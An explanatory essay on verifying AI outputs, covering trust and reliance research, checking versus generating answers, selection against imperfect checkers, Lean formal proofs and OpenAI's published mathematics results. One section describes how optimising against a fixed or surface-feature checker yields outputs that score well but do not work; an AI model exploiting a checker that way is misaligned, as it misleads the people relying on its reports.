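# Verifying AI Outputs: Objective Performance Measures and Human Trust

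## Verification, trust and reliance: the basic terms

People who use AI systems have to decide which outputs to accept. They can check the output, rely on how well the system has done on similar tasks, or rely on their trust in it. Computer scientists mostly study how to score systems, while psychologists and human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have mostly studied trust. The two groups use some of the same words to mean different things, so it helps to define the terms using a single example.

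Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for past court decisions that support a motion (a request that a judge make a particular ruling). The system returns five cases with a paragraph on each. The lawyer can confirm that a case exists by looking it up in a legal database, which takes about a minute. Checking whether it supports the argument takes longer, because the lawyer has to read the decision and needs the training to notice, for example, that the court was ruling on a different point. No one can verify whether the motion will succeed until the judge rules.

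We can ask whether the list is right, how often the system is right on tasks of this kind, and how confident the lawyer feels. The answers can differ a good deal. Suppose 95 of every 100 cases the system names are real and relevant, but one of the five it named today does not exist. The output is wrong, the system's record is still good, and the lawyer may feel anything from unease to complete confidence, depending on past experience with the tool and on how well the paragraph reads.

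Verification means checking an output against a standard that does not depend on how convincing the output seems. The lawyer verifies the case by searching for it in the database, not by rereading the system's summary, however carefully, and finding it persuasive. Asking the system whether the case is real does not help much either, because the reply also needs checking.

Scoring outputs in bulk requires ground truth, meaning the answer or outcome that the scorer treats as correct, though it may contain mistakes. The court record can serve as ground truth for whether a case exists. To decide whether the case is relevant, the scorer would probably have to ask experienced lawyers, who may disagree with each other. The judge's ruling could serve for the motion as a whole, although good arguments sometimes lose.

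An objective performance measure is a score computed from outputs and ground truth by a fixed rule, so anyone who applies the rule gets the same result. One example is the share of cited cases that appear in a legal database. "Objective" describes only the scoring, so a high score doesn't mean the outputs are useful. A system that cited the same famous case in reply to every request would get a perfect score on this measure but be of no use to a lawyer.

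### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews several decades of work on trust between people and on trust in machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter: the person is unsure whether the system will perform as needed, and they could come to harm if it does not. A lawyer who has looked up every citation is no longer uncertain whether the cases exist and needs no trust on that point. Someone who asks for a case out of curiosity may be uncertain whether it exists but has little to lose if it does not.

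Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an output or acting on it. Trustworthiness is the system's capacity to perform as needed, whatever anyone believes about it. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) make much the same distinction in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. They call reliability a property of the automation and trust a property of the human.

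Lee and See separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Many other factors can therefore affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. Kelly and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which operators' use of automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their ability to do the job by hand. Lee and Moray could predict when operators would take back manual control from their trust and self-confidence, and in some cases their equation accounted for over 80% of the variance.

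Time pressure tends to make people rely more on AI-written text, because the answer is already on the screen and checking it takes time. In a control room, by contrast, switching the automation on was the step that took effort. A lawyer who distrusts the tool may therefore file its citations unchecked because the deadline is an hour away, while a colleague who trusts it completely may look up every case because the firm insists. It would be a mistake to infer how much either lawyer trusts the tool from this behaviour.

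Researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, Irlenbusch (2026) uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. This usage is practical because experimenters rarely observe trust directly and have to work from what people do, such as taking advice or delegating a decision. Lee and See object that workload and self-confidence also change what people do, so a researcher who equates trust with behaviour will attribute their effects to trust. The objection seems right for anyone who wants to know why a user accepted a bad answer. Irlenbusch accepts much of this objection, noting that people may hand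 their data to an AI system because they are inattentive or under pressure, so disclosure alone is not evidence of trust.

Some philosophers doubt that software can be an object of trust. Irlenbusch summarises Durán and Pozzi's view that reliance may rest on observed regularities, whereas trust often involves expectations of goodwill and mutual obligation. On this view, the lawyer would be relying on the tool much as people rely on a bridge. Lee and See's definition avoids the dispute because it requires only an expectation of help with one's goals. They name three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the lawyer, these are whether the tool has cited real cases before, whether it searches a collection of decisions or composes citations from patterns in text, and what its developer meant it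 to be used for. Goodwill is relevant to purpose, but it is the goodwill of the people who made the tool.

### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. The lawyer overrelies by filing a brief that cites a nonexistent case, and underrelies by discarding a sound citation because the tool made a mistake last week.

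These definitions depend only on the result, while others take into account what the user had reason to believe. Irlenbusch defines over-reliance as following an AI system despite evidence that it is unreliable, and under-reliance as rejecting a useful one despite credible evidence that it performs well. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same person. If a lawyer spot-checks citations from a tool with an excellent record and misses the one bad case, that is over-reliance judged by the result, but it may have been sensible given the evidence available.

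Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people supervising reliable automation missed faults, and other researchers often cite this finding as proof of complacency. Moray re-analysed the work in 1999 and concluded that the operators had most probably behaved optimally. According to Kelly and colleagues, he reasoned that it is rational to check a system less often when it rarely fails, and that even the best possible checking schedule will miss some faults. A count of missed faults therefore cannot show that the operators were careless. To show that, a researcher would have to compare how often they checked with how often they should have. Likewise, the number of wrong AI answers people accept in an experiment measures the damage but does not show whether they checked too little.

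Whether trust is appropriate depends on whether it is calibrated and warranted. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's performance and warranted when it results from the system's trustworthiness.

### Origins in research on automated machinery

Most of this vocabulary predates modern AI and comes from studies of chemical plants, cockpits and control rooms, where engineers had automated routine control but kept a person on hand for emergencies.

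Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and the emergencies that call for it tend to need more skill than usual.

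Her most serious irony concerns checking. The company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to make sure that it makes them well. The computer works faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is also unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree, if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called the operator's task "an impossible task". The lawyer is better off in one respect, because there is time to check a list of cases, but the difficulty is the same when a system does work that its user could not have done. Thirty years after Bainbridge, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and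 found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Experiments on trust itself began a little later. Kelly and colleagues trace them to Bonnie Muir's doctoral work in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, published in 1987 and 1994. Muir took a model of trust between people in close relationships and applied it to machines. In that model, trust starts with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith, which goes beyond the evidence to cover situations that have not yet come up. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit her 1987 paper with the idea that trust begins with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do.

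Muir and Moray then ran two experiments in which people supervised a simulated process plant. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even faults that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust could also spread within a pump. When a pump's display performed badly, operators trusted its control system less, although the control system was working well. Their distrust did not spread to separate pumps of a similar kind. The operators were responding to evidence, but the competence they perceived could differ from how well the plant was running, which is why trust and trustworthiness need separate terms.

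In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. When a fault is rare, most alarms will be false even if the system is sensitive, and people learn to ignore them. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983.

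Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. But people can also fail to use a machine for reasons other than distrust. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connects this with what skill means to people rather than with doubts about the equipment. An operator who keeps in practice knows that he can take over, and his standing at work depends partly on that.

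### What generative AI changed

The automation in these studies had a fairly definite job, such as holding a pump at its rate or keeping a ship on course, so it was clear whether it had succeeded. Later experiments on computer advice also used tasks with a known correct answer. A person made a judgement, saw a recommendation, and then accepted or overrode it, and researchers could mark each acceptance as right or wrong.

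Generative AI, which produces text, code or images in response to a request, often doesn't fit this pattern well. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, point out that a student who writes an essay with a chatbot gets no single recommendation to accept or reject. The student asks, rewrites and asks again, so the finished text is partly the student's and partly the chatbot's, and there is no correct essay to compare it with. Researchers also learn little now from whether a student uses AI. In a 2026 survey that Hossain and Nawmi cite, 95% of UK undergraduates used AI in some way and 94% used generative AI to support assessed work. These figures include both students who question every sentence and students who paste in whatever they get.

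They propose describing the different forms reliance takes instead of treating it as an amount that should match the system's accuracy. They asked 382 undergraduates at one American university about their habits and interviewed 14 of them. They found that critically evaluating the output and depending on it were separate dimensions, so a student's score on one can't simply be inferred from the score on the other. The scale records what students say they do, so it cannot show whether the text they accepted was good.

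The argument is also narrower than it may seem, because an open-ended text can contain many claims that are simply true or false. If the lawyer asks for a full draft of the motion and not only a list of cases, there will be no single correct draft, and two good lawyers might write quite different ones. But there is still ground truth about whether each cited case exists and whether each quotation matches the decision. To judge the choice of argument and the emphasis, the lawyer has only professional judgement and perhaps, later, the ruling.

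These parts are harder to separate when a draft is well written. Irlenbusch notes that generative systems add fluency, interactivity and a sense of social presence to the older concerns about accuracy and bias. An operator could judge a warning light on a control panel by little except how often it had been right. A chatbot, however, describes invented cases in the same confident, well-organised prose as real ones.

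## When a single AI output can be checked

Checking an answer is easier than producing one in many tasks, for two different reasons, but not in some common ones. Where it is easier, a user can give an AI system the hard part of the task and only has to confirm the result.

### Finding an answer and confirming one

The first reason is that checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would reach the answer on the 23rd attempt, at 83. Someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, whether a person or an AI proposed it. The difference grows with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but an ordinary computer using published methods could not recover them from the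 product in any useful time. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difficulty.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. ("Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) points out that if P and NP differ, some problems must be hard to solve but easy to check. Most researchers believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, and factoring could turn out to be easy even if they do.

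Experts can also be wrong about how much longer it takes to find a solution than to check one. The 3-SAT problem is to set true-or-false variables so that a set of short conditions all hold. Anyone can check a proposed setting by going through the conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, holds that the time needed to find a setting grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI claimed in late October 2026 to have disproved the hypothesis with a faster method, and a group that includes two of the people who proposed it is to review the proof. If the proof holds, the gap between finding and checking a solution is smaller than most experts thought, though finding one could still take much longer.

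The second reason is about memory. Most people find it easier to pick a name out of a list than to recall it unprompted. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked for the same difference in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up substance curing a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. They then asked each model either to supply the answer or to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The models learned to judge answers before they learned to supply them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. Two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

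Davidson and colleagues call the judging task verification, but it is weaker than verification as defined here, because the model can compare the answer only with its own memory. A further experiment shows this weakness. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a fact a new answer, the models began to supply the new answer but still accepted the old one. A person who remembers last year's tax threshold might similarly confirm an outdated figure because it looks familiar. By contrast, multiplying 83 by 97 would expose a wrong factor whatever the checker remembered.

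Some wrong answers are also easier to recognise than others. Davidson and colleagues give the example of proposed capitals for France, where "Banana" is far easier to rule out than "London". Language models mostly make plausible errors like "London". Davidson and colleagues also point out that if only one proposed answer in ten is wrong, a checker who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful checker has to do better than that.

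### Where checking is as hard as the work

Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, describes a case where producing an output is easier than checking it. A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. A program can produce a valid string by applying the rules in any order until it finishes. To check a given string, it has to work out whether some sequence of rules could have produced it. For the type of grammar that describes most programming languages, a standard checking method takes time proportional to the cube of the string's length. Peyrichou attributes the difference to the producer's freedom to choose a convenient string, which the checker doesn't have. Production can become as hard as checking, or harder, if the string must also meet tight requirements.

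Omissions are a more familiar difficulty. If an AI system lists the side effects of a drug, a reader can look up each one, but this won't reveal any that the list leaves out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in language models. In one experiment, models received a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all those that fitted. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions, judging scores rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, while scores for writing out the set rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

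Chen and colleagues then planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. The models found planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After subtracting false alarms on keys with no errors, the researchers could not be confident that the models detected omissions at all. The ratio may not hold for people, but they should also find omissions harder to catch, because a wrong entry is on the page to question, whereas finding a missing one means doing much of the work of compiling the list.

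When a full list of candidates exists, a reviewer can find omissions by checking whether each item belongs. Chen and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering almost closed the gap on the word lists, where the rule was short and the model could see every candidate. A lawyer looking for past decisions can't check for omissions this way because they have no list of every relevant case.

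A long report can be hard to verify even when each statement is easy to check. Suppose a report contains 200 factual statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole report is right is about 13%. At three minutes a statement, a full check takes ten hours. Checking 20 statements at random is faster, but if two of the 200 are wrong, the sample will miss both about four times in five. A report can also mislead without any false statements, for instance by describing three studies accurately and leaving out a fourth that contradicts them.

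The standard for checking a forecast does not exist when the forecast is made. If an AI system gives a company a 70% chance of meeting its sales target, the user can check the figures that went into the estimate and the arithmetic, but not the 70% itself. Even the outcome will be weak evidence, because a company with a 70% chance of meeting its target still misses it three times in ten. The user would need to see the results of many forecasts to judge whether the system forecasts well.

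Users can find some errors only by redoing the work. Suppose an AI system analyses a shop's records and reports that sales rose by 12%, but it has dropped every transaction without a date and doesn't mention this. The table adds up and the commentary matches it. To find the error, the user has to go back to the raw records and count the rows, which is already a good part of the analysis. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty, because they could judge the computer's decisions only by whether those decisions looked acceptable.

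### What a usable check requires

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) sets three conditions for an automatic checker. Its verdicts should follow the truth, running it should take far fewer resources than producing an answer, and a system trained to pass it should not be able to get false claims accepted. A human checker also needs access to the evidence and enough competence to interpret it.

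A sound standard separates right outputs from wrong ones, but many everyday standards do this imperfectly. A legal database may be a week behind the courts, and software tests may not cover the case in which the program breaks. Checkers also often lack access to what they need, because the source is behind a paywall or the AI system has summarised a meeting that nobody recorded. Even with access, they need the competence to make the comparison. Someone who cannot read Portuguese can't check an AI translation against the original Portuguese contract. They could hire a translator, but if checking the translation costs as much as translating the contract, using the AI system saves no money.

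The last condition, robustness to selection, is easy to overlook because a check that works well on one output can work much less well on the best of many. Users select when they ask a chatbot for ten versions of a paragraph and keep the best, and programmers do when they regenerate code until the tests pass. Reddy M and Karmakar show how much an imperfect checker worsens results in the simplest case.

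Suppose the system produces N outputs, each with a true quality G and a score P from the checker. We measure both in standard deviations from their averages and assume they follow a bell-shaped (jointly normal) distribution with correlation ρ, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose scores are unrelated to quality. The user keeps the output with the highest score.

Under these assumptions, the quality of each output splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it does not:

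G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Here Z is a random quantity with an average of zero that is independent of the scores. The user chooses by score alone, so the choice carries no information about Z, and the chosen output's Z is still zero on average. That leaves only the first term:

expected quality of the chosen output = ρ × expected highest score among N

With a perfect checker, score and quality are the same, so the expected quality is the expected highest score. An imperfect checker therefore achieves ρ times the gain of a perfect one. With ten outputs, a perfect checker gains about 1.54 standard deviations over the mean on average, and a checker with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.77. The weaker checker would need nearly 600 outputs to gain 1.54.

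The chosen output also looks better than it is. With N = 100 outputs and ρ = 0.5, the winner scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average but is only about 1.25 above average in quality. The difference widens as N grows. The derivation doesn't assume that the system deceives anyone, because picking the highest score is enough to favour outputs the checker overrates.

The formula is exact only under its assumptions, and Reddy M and Karmakar found that it predicted poorly outside them. In one test with short computer programs, a checker whose scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with quality achieved only about 0.32 of a perfect checker's value when choosing from 4,096 candidates. Some language models acting as judges did far better than the formula predicts, achieving 0.74 of the perfect value when choosing from 32 candidates, with a correlation of only about 0.12. Their scores matched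 quality badly overall, but they were good at picking out the top candidates. In every test, better checkers still got more out of selection.

Choosing from more candidates can also make results worse, which the formula does not predict. In a smaller test, Reddy M and Karmakar compared a checker that ran each program with one that judged programs by surface features, such as length and the operations used. As the number of candidates rose to 2,048, the share of test cases that the chosen program got right rose from 0.08 to 0.83 with the first checker. With the second, it peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10, even though the checker kept giving the chosen programs higher scores. More candidates made the checker more likely to find a program that had all the right surface features but did not work. In a larger set of programs, the second checker's results levelled off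 instead of falling.

Training a system against a fixed checker has a similar effect. Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories that would score well on a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose steadily during training, but the stories showed no consistent improvement over the original model's in comparisons. A user who keeps asking until an answer looks convincing is selecting answers in the same way, with their own impression as the checker.

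### When a check is worth its cost

A check can meet all these conditions and still not be worth making. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of the check. A user who does not check can expect to lose p × L. A user who does check pays c and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

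p × d × L > c

Suppose an accountant thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI-prepared tax calculation is wrong, that a review would find 80% of errors, and that a mistake would cost the client £1,000. The review would save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £40, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. At £60 an hour, £40 covers 40 minutes of work. A quicker review that finds only 20% of errors would save an average of £10, so it is worth doing if it takes less than ten minutes.

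The rule leaves out false alarms. If the review also rejects 5% of correct calculations, and replacing each one costs £200, false alarms add an expected cost of £9.50 and lower the limit to £30.50. The rule also treats a detected error as free to fix. If fixing it costs £300, finding it saves only £700, and the limit without false alarms is £28.

Other omissions are harder to quantify. The rule uses a single average loss, but the errors that a check misses may cause larger losses than average. A reviewer checking the tax calculation will notice a misplaced decimal point sooner than a wrong assumption about where the client lives. The rule also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £1,000, but a small firm that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to consider that risk worse. Sometimes the loss falls on somebody else, such as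 a patient or tenant, who has no say in whether anyone checks the output.

Checking can also be worth more than the rule implies. Each check gives the user evidence of how often the system is wrong, which improves the next estimate of p, and it keeps the user in practice. The rule does not include a way to estimate p. Most users have at best a rough idea of how often a system is wrong on a given kind of task, and the output in front of them may not be typical.

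### Formal proof

Formal proof in mathematics comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians check them by reading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes this checking as extremely labour-intensive. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems, and it concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review.

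Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however well written it is. As Reddy M and Karmakar write, "a proof checker cannot be flattered". Making many attempts and keeping only the proof that passes is also harmless, because a proof that passes on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one that passes on the first.

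The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another always gives a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. One can therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem may also include an assumption that nothing satisfies, in which case it is true but applies to nothing. Epoch AI accordingly limits its confidence in Lean to cases where someone has formalised the problem statement correctly. Reservoir's page for *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, describes careful human review as the main protection against faulty statements.

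This leaves the human checker with much less to read. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but a person checking the translation into Lean can leave the proofs to the kernel and read only the formal statements of the results and the definitions they use. Understanding those definitions takes expertise. If the system that writes the proof also writes the statement, selection becomes a danger again, because the system may settle on a version that is easier to prove than the original problem.

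Running the Lean check takes little effort, but someone first has to write the formal proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model spent 88 hours solving a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and 17 hours formalising and verifying the solution. A later proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, took longer to formalise. OpenAI's announcement dates the prose proof to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October, more than five weeks later.

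The Yang–Mills case also shows how much can depend on the statement. When OpenAI announced the result on 26 October without releasing the details, Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that it was hard to know what the company claimed to have proved. OpenAI did not say, for example, whether it had proved that the theory exists in infinite space or only in a finite volume, which would be a lesser result. The company asked five outside physicists to examine the work. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof, but they could vouch for the result because the kernel had checked the steps. Other physicists could not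 yet read the prose proof for themselves.

Lean cannot show that a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had in fact found existing papers that the list's keeper did not know about. Even if every proof had passed Lean, someone would still have had to search the literature for earlier solutions.

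### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended how to publish such results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group did not endorse the findings.

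Only some of the results had Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that, according to a company representative, about half had gone out without full verification. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Coverage varied by field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

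The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus swapped with a minus). The mistake invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's November article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks a proof, and Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The episode also shows that the L in the cost rule can be larger than it looks, because an error in one result spreads to whatever other people build on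 it.

Outside judgements of the results without Lean proofs are still mostly predictions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of these results to turn out correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would help with the selection problem, because readers now see only the attempts that OpenAI thought worth publishing, and any errors left in the unformalised ones are those that its own review missed.

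Many experts have struggled even to read the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming to go through just the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". But that reply is also an unchecked AI output, so it doesn't settle whether the proof is right.

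The best-known result with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find even an approximate answer that improves on a standard method. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was "pretty sure" the proof was right because of the Lean certificate, but that almost no human had understood any of the new proofs. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked an AI model, Astra, for a clear statement of what one of the proof's main components does, and it pieced one together from claims scattered through the text.

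## What a system's track record shows about its next output

A user who doesn't check an output can still estimate p, the chance of error in the cost rule, from how often the system has been wrong on similar work. This means running the system on a sample of tasks, scoring each output against ground truth, and assuming that the error rate will be about the same for unscored outputs.

### How much a sample shows

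Suppose a law firm looks up 100 citations from its AI tool and finds that 90 are right. The best estimate of the tool's accuracy is 90%, but a tool that is right 87% or 92% of the time in the long run could easily have produced the same result. A confidence interval is a range of long-run rates that fit the sample reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate r that satisfies

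|0.90 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/100)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the share of right answers varies by chance from one sample of 100 to another. In about 95% of samples, that share is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Solving for r gives a range of about 83% to 94%. The range extends further below 90% than above it because samples vary more when the true rate is closer to 50%.

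The "95%" means that if many firms ran tests like this, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate for the tool they tested. No firm could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of the other 5%. Looking up four times as many citations only halves the width of the interval, so 360 right out of 400 gives about 87% to 93%. With 100 citations each, a tool that got 90 right may well be no better than one that got 86.

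### A record with no failures

If the firm finds no errors at all, its best estimate of the failure rate is zero, which is almost certainly too optimistic. It can still work out how high the rate might be. If the tool fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

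(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. A single failure in those trials would raise the limit to about 1.6% (4.7/n for n trials).

Small samples with no failures are common in practice. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects in industrial products and sends its less confident classifications to a person for review. It was confident enough to skip review in 33 test cases and got all 33 right. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 9% on its failure rate. The paper's exact 95% interval for accuracy runs from 89.43% to 100%, which allows a failure rate of nearly 11%. This limit is a little higher than the rule of three's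 because the interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, rather than 5% at one end.

A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to support a claim that a system fails less than once in a million trials. Someone also has to check that each trial succeeded, which at three minutes a check would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

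Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they began to use software to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a firm estimate.

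Such a requirement is more reasonable than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

They reach much the same conclusion about testing as Butler and Finelli, but by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who started with no view either way, the chance that it will run for a further t hours is

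t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. Without other evidence, someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure needs to have seen a billion already.

Fixing faults as they appear improves a system's reliability less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the remaining faults are harder to find and make less difference when fixed. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

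*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

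The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the failure is. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would support the same claim about injuries. By 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but they are evidence about real driving only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very long tests feasible. They argue that the main doubts are then whether the test set-up is sound and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly.

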